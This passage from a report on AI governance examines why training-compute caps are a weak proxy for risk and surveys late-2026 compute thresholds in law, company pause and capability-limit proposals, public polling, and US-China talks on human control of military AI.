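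Even a perfectly enforced cap on compute would not directly limit danger. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability is loose. Rahman cites Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4. On the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), tripling compute with the same methods adds about 0.19 points, but GPT-5 scores 1.05 points higher than GPT-4. Most of the improvement must have come from something that a cap on training compute would not count.

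Risk also does not always increase with capability. A small model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a large one that writes poetry. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report most training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but allowed for this difference by setting the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Defenders of compute caps can reply that compute is easy to measure and that developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. A test of capability comes only after the model exists, when someone may already have stolen it. MIRI's treaty also allows inspectors to test models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and lower the thresholds if those models are too capable, which would correct some of the errors.

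### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

The laws Rahman lists use compute thresholds to determine who must follow safety rules, not to stop anyone from training. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents. The US executive order ended in January 2025.

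Some leading companies were calling for other kinds of limits. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to help develop better ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research continued during the delay. Amodei also asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and outside assessors working inside the companies.

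The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each new threshold. Machines could still overtake people under this proposal. To enforce the limits, regulators would need a way to measure intelligence well above the human level. Neither report mentions a worldwide cap on training compute or on hardware.

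*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll from The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll result doesn't show how many people would accept a treaty that registers chips and restricts research.

At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and China's President Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes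 that agreement, which concerns military use of AI rather than limits on computing power.
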